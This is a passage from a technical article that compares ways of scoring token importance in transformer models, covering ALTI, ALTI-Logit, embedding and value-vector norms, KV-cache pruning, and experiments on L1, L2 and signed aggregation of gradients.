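$$(x \cdot u)(g \cdot u)$$

This number stays the same whichever axes are used, as long as $u$ rotates with the model. If it were positive for one known direction and negative for another, that would be better evidence of opposing influences than the signs of entries whose meaning is unknown.

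One can test how much an L1 ranking depends on the axes by multiplying every token's embedding and gradient by the same random orthogonal matrix and recomputing the scores, without changing the model. If the order of the tokens changes substantially, the original ranking relied on the trained axes. The ranking may still be valid, but justifying it then requires evidence that those axes matter.

### Comparing each contribution with the result

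Some methods keep direction by comparing a token's vector with another vector before reducing it to a score. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, introduced one called ALTI. It builds on a way of splitting up the attention block, the part of a layer that combines information from different tokens. If we hold the attention weights and the normalization scale fixed, the block's output for token $i$ is a sum of one vector per input token and a constant:

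$$y_i = \sum_j T_i(x_j) + \text{constant}$$

The vector $T_i(x_j)$ is what token $j$ adds to the output. Kobayashi and colleagues had scored it by its L2 norm in 2021. Ferrando and colleagues object that this ignores direction, and that squaring gives too much weight to outlier dimensions. ALTI instead measures how close each contribution is to the whole output, using the L1 norm of the difference:

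$$d_{ij} = \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1$$

It then subtracts this distance from the L1 norm of the output, sets negative results to zero, and divides by the total:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - d_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - d_{ik})}$$

Suppose three tokens contribute (6, 2), (3, 1) and (−3, −1), and the constant is zero. The output is (6, 2), with an L1 norm of 8.

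| Contribution | Its L1 norm | Distance to the output | 8 minus distance | ALTI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 2) | 8 | 0 | 8 | 67% |
| (3, 1) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 33% |
| (−3, −1) | 4 | 12 | −4, set to 0 | 0% |

The contributions (3, 1) and (−3, −1) have equal norms, but ALTI takes direction into account and gives a share only to the one that points towards the output. One weakness is that the shares don't show opposition. These two contributions cancel exactly, but one gets a third of the credit and the other gets none.

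The shares for one layer form a matrix, with a row for each output token and a column for each input token. Multiplying the matrices of all layers traces the information back to the original text:

$$R = C^{L} \cdot C^{L-1} \cdots C^{1}$$

For a classifier, the token scores are the row for the special token whose final vector represents the whole text.

Ferrando and colleagues tested the effects of direction and choice of norm separately, on three models and four datasets. They removed the highest-scoring tokens and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell, so a larger drop is better. Scoring contributions by their L2 norm gave an average drop of 0.168 over the twelve combinations. Scoring them by their L2 distance to the output increased the drop to 0.266, and using L1 distance increased it to 0.295. Most of the improvement therefore came from taking direction into account.

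The L1 version did better than the L2 version in eleven of the twelve combinations, which fits the argument about outlier dimensions. But L1 distance depends on the axes, so a rotated copy of the model could give different shares. If the axes were chosen at random, the two distances would differ mostly by a constant factor, and the advantage of L1 should largely disappear.

Ferrando and colleagues also compared explanations across ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. ALTI's explanations were more consistent across models than those of gradient methods. They based this test on implementation invariance, the principle that models with identical outputs for every input should get identical explanations. But models that give similar predictions can still compute them differently, so some differences between their explanations may be correct.

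ALTI also leaves out the final classifier, so its scores are the same for "positive" and "negative". They measure how much of each token reaches the last layer, but not which answer the token supports.

### Projecting onto the predicted token

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* adds the missing output direction in a method called ALTI-Logit. A language model scores each candidate next token $w$ with the dot product of its final vector and a vector $U_w$ that belongs to that candidate. This score is the logit. The final vector is a sum of everything the layers have added, so the logit can be split the same way. What the representation of token $j$ adds through attention in one layer is

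$$\Delta \text{logit}_{w \leftarrow j} = T(x_j) \cdot U_w$$

If $U_w$ is (1, 1), the contributions (6, 2), (3, 1) and (−3, −1) add 8, 4 and −4 to the logit. Their total of 8 equals the dot product of the combined vector (6, 2) with $U_w$. If $U_w$ is (1, −3), all three add zero, however long they are. So the amount a contribution adds depends on the candidate token, and its sign shows whether the contribution raises or lowers that token's score.

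In later layers, the vector at each position already mixes information from several tokens. ALTI-Logit uses the ALTI shares to divide its contribution among them. For example, suppose the vectors at two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". If "upon" makes up half of the vector that adds 10 and a quarter of the other, its contribution is

$$10 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + 4 \cdot \tfrac{1}{4} = 6$$

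Adding these contributions over all layers gives the token's score. To explain why the model chose one word over another, the method subtracts the scores for the alternative from the scores for the chosen word. Unlike the contrastive gradient norm, this difference changes sign when the two words are swapped.

In "A report about the Impressionists has", "report" requires "has" rather than "have". ALTI-Logit picked out "report", while the L1 norm of the gradient, gradient times input, and erasure did not, and they disagreed with one another. ALTI-Logit also matched the expected words better than these methods across the paper's grammatical tests. A simpler version that skips the ALTI shares did about as well overall, but worse when the relevant word was far from the prediction. As with Yin and Neubig's tests, matching the expected words doesn't prove that the model used them.

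ALTI-Logit's scores cover only what attention adds to the logit. The feed-forward parts of each layer also add to it, but ALTI-Logit doesn't divide their contribution among the input tokens, so the token scores don't add up to the full logit. The dot products with $U_w$ are the same in any axes, but the ALTI shares depend on the axes, so only the simpler version, which doesn't use them, is fully independent of the choice of axes.

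## Using the size of a token's own vector as its importance

Some methods skip attributions and sum the absolute values of a vector that represents the token itself, such as its embedding. They need no gradients, and some don't need access to the model. But they assume that a token with a large vector has a large influence on the output, and that assumption needs its own justification.

In a linear model, a token contributes the dot product of its embedding $x$ and the slopes $g$. The L1 norm of the embedding only sets an upper limit on this contribution:

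$$\lvert x \cdot g \rvert \le \lVert x \rVert_1 \cdot \max_k \lvert g_k \rvert$$

In the invented sentiment model, the embedding of "film" has an L1 norm of 5 and its steepest slope is 3, so the limit on its contribution is 15, but its actual contribution is 0. A larger embedding raises the limit, but the contribution also depends on the slopes, which are calculated for a particular output. A heatmap of embedding norms is therefore the same for "positive" and "negative", and "film" gets the same score in a film review as in a shopping list.

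Some models remove the length of the embedding before the first attention block. Llama 2 does this with RMSNorm, so doubling an embedding doesn't change what that block receives. The length still has an indirect effect, because the model adds the block's output to the original embedding, and the same addition changes a long vector proportionally less than a short one.

### Three scores from a table of word vectors

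*VISTA*, from the software company Infosys, takes its word vectors from GloVe, a table with 50 entries per word. With $E$ for the sum of the prompt's vectors and $P_k = E - e_k$ for the sum without word $k$, each word receives an angle score, a length score and a dimension score:

$$A_k = \frac{1 - \cos(E, P_k)}{2}, \qquad M_k = \frac{\bigl\lvert \lVert E \rVert_2 - \lVert P_k \rVert_2 \bigr\rvert}{\lVert E \rVert_2}, \qquad D_k = \sum_j \lvert e_{kj} \rvert \, w_{kj}$$

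The word's importance is the product $A_k M_k D_k$. The weight $w_{kj}$ is larger when the word's entry and the prompt's total have opposite signs in dimension $j$, on the theory that such a word adds contrast. The paper doesn't specify the weights' values. If they were 1 for matching signs and 2 for opposite signs, the dimension score would be between one and two times the word's L1 norm. In a prompt whose total has the signs (+, −, +, +), "film" with the vector (1, −1, 2, 1) would have a dimension score of 5, and a word with the vector (−1, 1, −2, −1) would have a dimension score of 10.

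*VISTA* justifies this score by claiming that each GloVe dimension encodes a semantic feature, such as abstractness or sentiment, but it offers no evidence. GloVe's training fits dot products between vectors, which stay the same if all the vectors rotate together, so the training objective doesn't tie features to particular axes. Such a rotation would leave the angle and length scores unchanged but could change the dimension score.

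More seriously, none of the three scores uses the language model or its predictions, although *VISTA* says that its maps show how tokens contribute to model predictions. The scores would be the same for an untrained model as for a trained one. They also ignore word order, so each word in "dog bites man" has the same score as in "man bites dog". One of the paper's fallbacks for a word missing from GloVe is a vector of zeros, which gives the word zero importance however much the model relies on it.

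*VISTA* lists being "model-agnostic" as an advantage of the method. LIME is also model-agnostic, but it runs the model, whereas this method never does and so can only describe the prompt.

The paper's evaluation is a single worked example, "The AI system processes natural language effectively". "AI" scores highest at 10.60, followed by "processes" at 6.94, and "The" scores lowest at 0.0018. These scores can't all follow from the formulas, though they look plausible. The angle score of 0.89 for "AI" means the other six words add up to a vector pointing away from the prompt's total, so "AI" alone would have to supply more than 100% of the total along the total's direction. The same is true of "system", "processes", "language" and "effectively". The seven words' shares must add up to 100%, but the published angle and length scores imply at least 668%.

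The treatment of negation is also inconsistent. According to *VISTA*, "not" may have low angle and length scores, but the dimension score ensures it gets appropriate weight. However, the method multiplies the scores, so if "not" had the angle and length scores of "The" and the dimension score of "AI", its importance would be 0.05 × 0.03 × 15.67 = 0.02, far below the 1.06 for "natural".

A second version trains a statistical model to predict each word's rank from the three scores and the word's position. Its training ranks come from the original product of scores, so even perfect predictions would only reproduce the method's ranking. The paper does not test whether removing the top words changes a language model's answer.

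### Long embeddings and rare words

There is better evidence that embedding length carries information. *NormXLogit* cites 2023 work by Oyama and colleagues showing that the length (norm) of a word's embedding reflects information gain, roughly how much we learn about the context from seeing the word. Rarer words tend to have longer embeddings. But a rare word can be informative without affecting the model's output. In a film review, the director's surname may be much rarer than "dull", even if only "dull" affects the predicted sentiment.

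*NormXLogit* therefore multiplies embedding length by a second quantity that depends on the output. It applies the classifier's last step, called the head, to the final vector $z_i$ of every token, and not only to the special token that represents the whole text:

$$s_i = \lVert x_i \rVert_2 \cdot h_c(z_i)$$

Here $h_c$ is the head's score for class $c$. Choosing another class changes $h_c$ and can reverse the sign of $s_i$, while the embedding length stays the same. One weakness is that a token's final vector contains information from the surrounding text, so a low positive score at "film" might come from "dull" next to it. *NormXLogit* argues that the final vector still mainly represents its own token. The head was also trained only on the special token's vector, so its scores for other tokens may be unreliable.

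The paper tested LLAMA 2, DeBERTa and BERT on sentiment analysis and two tasks about pairs of texts. One test removed or masked the highest-scoring tokens and measured how far the model's confidence in its prediction fell. The other kept only those tokens. Both used several proportions of the text. These are averages of the published results over the nine combinations of model and task:

| Token score | Drop without the top tokens (higher is better) | Drop with only the top tokens (lower is better) |
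|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.317 | 0.311 |
| Embedding L2 norm alone | 0.352 | 0.284 |
| Class score alone | 0.436 | 0.281 |
| Embedding norm times class score | 0.448 | 0.272 |
| Gradient times input, L1 norm | 0.387 | 0.229 |
| Integrated gradients, L1 norm | 0.389 | 0.236 |

The embedding norm did somewhat better than random numbers on average, though slightly worse for LLAMA 2 on both text-pair tasks. Most of the method's success in the first test came from the class score. Multiplying the class score by the norm improved it in six combinations, made it worse in two and left it the same in one.

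On average, the full method beat the gradient methods when the test removed the top tokens, but lost to them when the test kept only those tokens. *NormXLogit* explains this difference by saying that the method's top tokens matter through their context, which the second test removes. The gradient methods used the L1 norm, which discards signs, while the class score keeps its sign, so part of the full method's advantage in the first test could come from this difference in aggregation.

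Embedding length did best on a fourth task, rating how similar two sentences are. For DeBERTa, masking the tokens with the longest embeddings reduced the correlation between the model's ratings and the correct ones to 0.199, lower than for any other method. Random masking left it at 0.430. According to the paper, the sentence pairs often begin alike, and less frequent words towards the end determine the rating. A measure of rarity therefore works well on such data.

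A score can identify the expected word without explaining the model's prediction. *NormXLogit* compared scores with the deciding words in BLiMP, a grammar test, and the best match came from the head's score for the word "plural", although the model was predicting other words. The final vectors evidently contain information about grammatical number, whether or not the prediction depended on it.

### What an attention layer adds up

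The size of a value vector has a more direct connection to what the model computes. In each attention head, every token has a key vector and a value vector. The model compares the current token's query vector with each key by taking their dot product, then converts the results into attention weights $a_i$ that add up to 1. The head's output is a weighted sum of the value vectors:

$$y = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

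Token $i$ therefore adds exactly $a_i v_i$ to the output, and the size of this term is $a_i \lVert v_i \rVert$ under any norm. Kobayashi and colleagues used such norms to analyse Transformers in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). Attention weights alone leave out the size of the value vectors, as an invented head with three tokens shows:

| Token | Attention weight | Value vector | L1 norm of value | Weight times norm |
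|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.80 | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| film | 0.15 | (2, 1) | 3 | 0.45 |
| dull | 0.05 | (4, −4) | 8 | 0.40 |

The start marker has the highest attention weight, "dull" has the largest value vector, and "film" adds the most to the output. Multiplying the attention weight by the vector's norm gives the correct size of each term, but only for one head in one layer. It also ignores direction, which made a large difference in Ferrando and colleagues' tests.

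### Choosing which tokens to keep in memory

Value norms also have a practical use in saving memory. As a language model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache, which grows with the length of the text. One way to limit it is to discard the tokens that seem least important. Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*, propose a method called Value-Aware Token Pruning, which multiplies the attention $S_k$ that a token has received by the L1 norm of its value vector:

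$$I_k = S_k \cdot \lVert v_k \rVert_1$$

Guo and colleagues began by observing that value norms in LLaMA2-7B-chat vary widely between tokens in every layer and head. The most striking cases are attention sinks, tokens that receive very high attention whatever the text is about. These are usually the first token and the first full stop or line break, where Sun and colleagues also found massive activations. In most heads from layer 3 to layer 31, the sinks' value norms were close to zero. Guo and colleagues note that Kobayashi and colleagues had seen something similar in smaller models. In some heads of the last layer, however, the second sink had low attention but an unusually large value vector.

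They added value norms to two earlier methods. H2O adds up the attention a token has received from all later tokens, while Scissorhands, as they configured it, counts only attention from the latest 400. All methods discarded half the cache. They tested the methods on LongBench's 16 English tasks, which include answering questions about long documents, summarizing them and completing code. The averages below are calculated from the published scores, which combine several measures on a scale from 0 to 100.

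| Model | Earlier method | Attention only | With value norms | Full cache | Tasks improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | H2O | 31.8 | 32.2 | 32.7 | 12 of 16 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | Scissorhands | 31.7 | 32.4 | 32.7 | 13 of 16 |
| Vicuna-v1.5-7B | H2O | 30.5 | 31.5 | 31.8 | 12 of 16 |
| Vicuna-v1.5-7B | Scissorhands | 29.7 | 31.3 | 31.8 | 14 of 16 |

The gains are consistent but mostly small, though a few tasks improved much more. On TriviaQA, a question-answering task, Vicuna's score with H2O rose from 79.1 to 86.6.

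Guo and colleagues chose the L1 norm because it had the highest average score on four question-answering tasks, 28.00, compared with 27.70 for the L2 norm and 27.71 for the maximum norm. This is weak evidence for preferring L1, which came first on only two of the four tasks. Without Qasper, a task with 200 questions about scientific papers, the averages for L1 and L2 are almost equal, at 30.80 and 30.78.

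The results also don't isolate the effect of value norms, because the new method always keeps the first 20 tokens in LLaMA2 and the first 40 in Vicuna. Guo and colleagues added this rule to protect attention sinks, since removing a sink shifts the attention weights of the remaining tokens. If the queries and keys stay the same, removing token $k$ changes the head's output by

$$\Delta y = \frac{a_k}{1 - a_k}\,(y - v_k)$$

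The formula contains the difference between the output and the token's value vector, so removing a token can change the output even if its value vector is zero. In the invented head, the output is (0.58, −0.05). Removing the start marker changes it by 2.12 in L1 norm, compared with 0.44 for "film" and 0.39 for "dull". The start marker adds the least to the output, but removing it has the largest effect because its large share of attention then goes to the other two tokens.

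Keeping the first tokens may therefore explain some of the improvement from adding value norms to H2O. On TriviaQA with LLaMA2, StreamLLM, a simpler method that keeps only the first 20 tokens and the most recent ones, scored 86.5. H2O scored 85.4 without value norms and 86.1 with them. But StreamLLM did much worse on several other tasks, so keeping the first tokens probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. Testing a version of H2O that used attention alone but kept the same first tokens would separate their effect from that of the value norms.

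### Later tests of value norms

Dehghanighobadi and Fischer (2026), in *DepthKV*, discarded 60% of the cache and compared H2O's attention scores with versions multiplied by the L1 or L2 norm of the value vectors. They graded summaries by word overlap with a reference summary, and question answering by the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Task and model | Attention only | Times L1 norm | Times L2 norm | Full cache |
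|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of scientific papers, Gemma | 26.75 | 26.84 | 26.63 | 39.09 |
| Summaries of government reports, Gemma | 26.76 | 27.03 | 26.75 | 37.61 |
| HotpotQA questions, Gemma | 12 | 13 | 12 | 55 |
| HotpotQA questions, Llama 3.1 | 47 | 46 | 46 | 72 |
| Qasper questions, Gemma | 6 | 6 | 5 | 50 |
| Qasper questions, Llama 3.1 | 54 | 58 | 58 | 65 |

The largest gain, on Qasper with Llama 3.1, was four more correct answers out of 100. Dehghanighobadi and Fischer call the improvements on summaries "only marginal". Their own method, which keeps more tokens in some layers than in others, sometimes had a much larger effect. One version raised Llama 3.1's HotpotQA result from 47% to 67%.

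In *KVCompose*, Akulov, Sana and colleagues (2025) found that value norms differed by a factor of up to about 100, but including them in the score did not reliably help. They multiplied attention by the norm of the value vector, measured either before or after the head's output weights transform it. The second version is closer to the model's computation, because the head adds the transformed vector to the token's running vector. On a tenth of a long-text benchmark, Qwen models improved modestly in some settings, but Llama-3.1-8B clearly got worse, so they kept attention alone as their score. Llama may have got worse because multiplying by value norms lowers the rank of attention sinks, but they did not test this.

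### Short keys and high attention

Devoto, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple and Effective L2 Norm-Based Strategy for KV Cache Compression*, found that key vectors with a small L2 norm usually receive more attention, which is the reverse of what a size-based score assumes. The relationship was strong in most layers of Llama-2-7b, but weaker in the first two and in some around the twelfth.

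A short key can receive more attention than a long one because attention depends on the dot product of query and key, which reflects direction as well as length. For the query (4, 1), the key (1, 0) gives a dot product of 4, while the key (−1, 4) gives 0 although it is about four times as long. Devoto and colleagues observed that short keys tend to have a few large entries and many close to zero, and they suggest that many queries point in the direction of those large entries. Setting the large entries to zero changed the attention pattern substantially, whereas changing random entries did not. They acknowledge that they lack a full theoretical explanation, and they tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters.

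They also discarded tokens according to key length in all but the first two layers. A long-context version of Llama-2-7b, asked to find a passkey hidden in a long text, still succeeded every time after losing the 90% of stored tokens with the longest keys. It never succeeded when it kept only tokens with long keys. In a similar task, keeping the half with the shortest keys preserved 99% accuracy, while keeping only long keys reduced accuracy almost to zero. Random deletion did much less harm than keeping long keys, so treating longer keys as more important would have been worse than chance.

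High attention to a token doesn't establish that the token influenced a particular output. A start marker, for example, can receive most of a head's attention and add almost nothing to the head's output. The size of a token's own vector doesn't establish influence either. A rare surname can have a long embedding without affecting a review's verdict, and a common word such as "not" may reverse the verdict even if its embedding is short. Finding out whether a token influenced the verdict requires measuring how the verdict's score responds to that token.

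## Experiments that compare ways of aggregating

A fair comparison of two aggregations uses the same vectors and changes only the rule that turns each vector into a score. Many published comparisons, such as Yin and Neubig's, change the vector as well. Each of the five studies below includes at least one comparison that keeps the vector the same. The L1 and L2 norms of the gradient show almost no difference in these studies, and in most of them norms do much better than signed sums. But a signed score can fail these tests for reasons that have little to do with cancellation.

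### Planted shortcuts

It is hard to know which words a classifier really relies on, so Bastings and colleagues trained classifiers to rely on words of their choosing. They added texts with special tokens to a dataset and let those tokens decide the label. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token:** a text with "#0" has label 0 and a text with "#1" has label 1, whatever else it says.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" decide the label only if another special token is also present.
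- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the one that comes first decides the label.

The two-token shortcuts imitate a known flaw of film-review classifiers, which learn to rely mostly on ratings such as "3 out of 10" rather than the rest of the review. No single word of such a rating is enough to show whether the review is positive or negative.

The extra texts made each dataset 20% larger. Classifiers trained on the mixture labelled at least 99.7% of new shortcut texts correctly, while classifiers trained only on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing. The classifiers trained on the mixture must therefore have used the special tokens, so a faithful score should rank those tokens at the top.

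Precision measures how often it does. If the shortcut has one token, precision is the share of texts in which that token ranks first. If it has two, precision is the average share of them found in the top two places. Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time. They used single sentences from film reviews, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. These are averages of their published results over the three datasets:

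| Score | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L1 norm | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Gradient, signed mean | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Gradient times input, signed sum | 0.43 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

The first three rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they aggregate them. On BERT, both norms scored between 0.87 and 1.00 in every combination of dataset and shortcut, and the signed mean scored between 0.34 and 0.46. The norms scored lowest on the token-in-context shortcut in full film reviews, which are about ten times as long as the single sentences.

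The L1 and L2 norms had the same precision on BERT in all nine combinations, possibly because they rank 768-dimensional vectors almost identically unless the vectors line up with particular axes. A token that decides the label by itself may also have such a large gradient that it ranks first under any norm.

On the LSTM, the norms found single shortcut tokens well in the film reviews but not in the Wikipedia comments, where the L1 norm scored 0.29 and the L2 norm 0.37, compared with 0.59 for the signed mean. But the shortcut token's average rank was 2 under the norms and 6 under the signed mean, so when the norms missed the token, they usually still ranked it near the top.

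For two-token shortcuts, the norms scored close to 0.5 on the LSTM, the result a method gets if it always finds one token and misses the other. With ordered pairs in full film reviews, a reader would have had to go about 50 tokens down the ranked list on average to find both.

Gradient times input found every single-token shortcut on the LSTM but did badly on BERT. Bastings and colleagues hypothesize that the gradient norms worked so much better on BERT because its residual connections make its gradients less noisy. These connections let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it. They recommend the L2 norm of the gradient for finding simple shortcuts in BERT, but their results support the L1 norm equally well.

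They blame the signed mean for Pezeshkpour and colleagues' low success rate, which was 12–13% for single-token shortcuts in film-review sentences. But in their own test on the same type of data, the signed mean of the gradient still found the token in 41% of texts. The aggregation can therefore explain only part of the low rate, and the rest must come from other differences between the experiments.

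These results come from one training run per model, so small differences mean little. The planted tokens were also new to the vocabulary and completely determined the label, whereas real classifiers usually combine weaker evidence from many ordinary words.

### When the signed mean is only rounding error

The signed mean of the gradient is a strange score even in theory. It is proportional to the slope of the output when every entry of the embedding rises by the same amount, and nothing suggests that this direction has any special meaning for a word.

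In BERT the problem is worse, because the model applies LayerNorm to the embeddings before the first attention block. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's entries, so adding the same number $c$ to every entry of an embedding has no effect on the output:

$$f(x_i + c\,\mathbf{1}) = f(x_i) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ik}} = 0$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, and the other tokens' embeddings stay fixed. If the gradient is taken with respect to the word embeddings before LayerNorm, its signed sum is exactly zero for every token in every text. Any nonzero value a program returns is rounding error.

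The published results fit this explanation. Bastings and colleagues calculated gradients of both the classifier's raw score and the probability derived from it. For a given text, the two gradients differ only by a positive factor that is the same for all tokens, so they should give identical rankings. On BERT, the norms and gradient times input had the same precision with both gradients. The signed mean had different precision in six of the nine combinations, as expected if rounding decided the order.

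Rounding errors tend to be larger when the numbers being added are larger, but their signs are more or less arbitrary. The shortcut token has a large gradient, so it would come first in some texts and last in others. The average ranks show this pattern. In full film reviews with a single-token shortcut, the signed mean put the token first 41% of the time, but its average rank was 132, so its rank in the remaining reviews must have averaged about 223. A random order gave an average rank of 120 on the LSTM, which implies reviews of roughly 240 tokens, so when the token wasn't first, it was usually near the bottom.

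Gradient times input shows the same split on BERT, although LayerNorm doesn't force its signed sum to zero. It ranked the token first in 59% of the same reviews, but the token's average rank across all of them was 106, so its rank averaged about 257 in the remaining 41%. The token's score was apparently large in magnitude but often had the wrong sign. Ranking by the absolute value of the signed sum might have found the token in many of these reviews, but Bastings and colleagues don't report that aggregation.

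These calculations are inferences from rounded averages. If they are right, the signed mean's poor results on BERT show that this particular sum is useless, but those results aren't evidence against signed sums of other vectors. The LSTM's description mentions no such normalization, and if the model has none, its results are more informative. On the LSTM, the norms beat the signed mean of the gradient in seven of the nine combinations.

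### Agreement between translations

Zaman and Belinkov tested aggregations on the premise that a faithful method should give similar explanations for similar inputs. For a multilingual model, a sentence and its translation are similar inputs, so the test doesn't require planting anything or removing words. They trained two such models, multilingual BERT and XLM-R, three times each to judge whether one English sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

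They then scored the words of each English text and of its Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French translations. A separate program matched the words across languages. For example, when "8pm" matched "20 Uhr" in German, they added the scores of "20" and "Uhr" and compared the total with the score of "8pm". They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the words rank in the same order by score in both languages and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

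They also compared the scores with words that people had highlighted as reasons for the correct answer, using English texts and an English BERT. They measured agreement with mean average precision, which is 1 if every highlighted word ranks above every other word.

| Vector | Translations, mean | Translations, L2 norm | Highlights, mean | Highlights, L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
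| Absolute gradient (Saliency) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Embedding | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.44 |

Saliency is the only vector for which the mean did as well as the L2 norm in both tests. Captum takes the absolute values of saliency scores by default, so their mean is a rescaled L1 norm. The unrounded correlations were 0.5676 for the L1 norm and 0.5664 for the L2 norm.

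Guided backpropagation and Saliency have identical results under the L2 norm, to all four published decimals. If they started from the same gradients here too, the two means differ only in whether absolute values are taken first, and taking them raised the correlation from 0.00 to 0.57. But multilingual BERT and XLM-R also apply LayerNorm to their embeddings, so the signed mean was probably rounding error again. Unrelated rounding errors in two languages would produce a correlation of zero.

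The rows for gradient times input and integrated gradients are better evidence against signed means, because LayerNorm doesn't force those sums to zero. For gradient times input, switching from the mean to the L2 norm raised the correlation from 0.06 to 0.72, the highest in the study.

### A high score without looking at the output

The last row of the table casts doubt on what the translation test measures. Captum's Layer Activation method returns a chosen layer's output. Zaman and Belinkov chose the embedding layer, so the vector is the token's embedding. Its L2 norm does not use the model's answer, yet it reached a correlation of 0.70, second only to gradient times input.

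The correlation also varied by less than 0.001 between the three training runs of each model, so the test was measuring something about the words that barely depends on what the model learned for the task. Word frequency is a likely candidate, since it is related to embedding length and rare words often have rare translations.

On multilingual BERT, the average of an embedding's entries had a correlation of 0.697, nearly the same as the L2 norm's 0.699, although there is no obvious reason for this average to measure importance. On XLM-R, its correlation was only 0.41, compared with 0.69 for the L2 norm.

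Agreement between translations is therefore at best a necessary condition for faithfulness. A method is probably unreliable if it gives unrelated scores to a sentence and its translation, but consistent scores may only reflect properties of the words. This also weakens the case for gradient times input, the winning method. It multiplies the gradient by the embedding, so its lead over the gradient's L2 norm (0.72 to 0.57) could come from the embedding's size.

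Agreement with human highlights separates the gradient norms, which scored 0.65, more clearly from the embedding's L2 norm, which scored only 0.44. But this agreement measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

Zaman and Belinkov also tried deleting the top-ranked words and measuring how far the probability of the predicted answer fell. The methods hardly differed on this test. The drop was 0.316 for the L2 norm of the gradient, 0.308 for its L1 norm and 0.311 for the L2 norm of the embedding. The results for all methods had a standard deviation of 0.01, compared with 0.25 in the translation test. Zaman and Belinkov blame the unnatural texts that deletion produces, which the model never saw in training.

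### Masking words in three kinds of network

Atanasova and colleagues covered more models and tasks. They trained BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network, which examines a few neighbouring words at a time. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, classifying film reviews and classifying tweets by sentiment. They trained each model five times on each task, so their averages depend less on chance than those of Bastings and colleagues.

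To test faithfulness, they masked 10% of the words, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, starting with the highest-scoring words. They plotted the model's performance at each step and measured the area under the curve. A smaller area means that performance fell sooner, so lower is better. These are averages over the nine combinations of network and task:

| Vector | Mean | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 39.7 | 39.7 |
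| Guided backpropagation | 52.5 | 39.7 |
| Gradient times input | 54.7 | 39.1 |

The mean for Saliency is probably an L1 norm, for the reasons given earlier, and its score matches the L2 norm's to one decimal place. The other two means keep signs and do about as badly as a random order, which scored 53.9.

For BERT on film reviews, norms didn't help either, though the averages don't show this. The areas were 49.3 for Saliency's mean, 49.1 for its L2 norm and 49.3 for random order. The signed mean of gradient times input was far worse than random, at 64.5, so the words it ranked highest were less useful to the model than words picked at random. Random mistakes about importance would not produce this result, but a systematically wrong sign could, because it moves the most useful words to the end of the list.

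Comparing the scores with human highlights gave similar results. For gradient times input, mean average precision was 0.49 with the L2 norm, 0.38 with the signed mean and 0.32 for random scores. The signed mean did slightly better in one combination, the convolutional network on film reviews, where it scored 0.121 and the L2 norm scored 0.113.

Averaging failed only where positive and negative entries could cancel or leave a total with the wrong sign. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that averaging over so many values smooths out the differences between tokens, but that can't be the full explanation, because averaging leaves the order of the tokens unchanged and Saliency did well with it.

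Their LSTM results also conflict with those of Bastings and colleagues, who found the signed sum of gradient times input much better than gradient norms for LSTMs. In the masking test, the signed mean of gradient times input had an average area of 47.3, compared with 37.2 for both Saliency scores. The signed mean and signed sum rank tokens identically, so using one instead of the other doesn't explain the conflict. The studies used different LSTMs and different tests, one with planted tokens and the other with ordinary words masked. Either difference could matter, so knowing the type of network isn't enough to choose an aggregation.

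One of the tests by Atanasova and colleagues does take some account of signs. It checks whether the differences between a text's token scores for the predicted class and its scores for the other classes predict the model's confidence. For gradient times input on BERT, after balancing the data across confidence levels, the signed mean had a lower average error than the L2 norm on sentence pairs (0.242 against 0.258) and tweets (0.237 against 0.252). The L2 norm was slightly better on film reviews (0.193 against 0.198). They also report that the signed mean of gradient times input predicted the convolutional network's confidence better. These differences are small, and methods that remove words and rerun the model predicted confidence best, but the ranking of the two aggregations reverses on two of the three tasks.

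### Medical notes with a known rule

Sushil and colleagues built a dataset so that they would know which words determined the label. They assembled documents from real sentences in hospital notes, including one about an infection and several about signs of inflammation such as a fast heartbeat. A document counted as a case of sepsis if it affirmed the infection and at least two of the signs. The label therefore depended on the medical terms and any words that negated them, such as "no signs of".

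They trained LSTM classifiers on these documents and checked how many of the top-ranked words belonged to this set. If a document had ten relevant words, they looked at the top ten. They ranked words by absolute score, so a word with a large negative sum could still come first. The results for three of the classifiers were:

| Size of LSTM and embedding | Gradient, squared L2 norm | Gradient, absolute signed sum | Gradient times input, absolute signed sum |
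|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 50 | 23.7% | 21.5% | 35.4% |
| 50 and 100 | 38.2% | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| 50 and 50 | 26.5% | 25.1% | 36.1% |

The first two columns of results use the same vectors, and the L2 norm beat the absolute signed sum by only 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points, a much smaller gap than in the other studies. This supports the idea that signed scores do badly elsewhere partly because a wrong sign sends an important word to the bottom of the list. Taking the absolute value of the sum removes that problem and leaves only cancellation inside the vector, which had little effect here.

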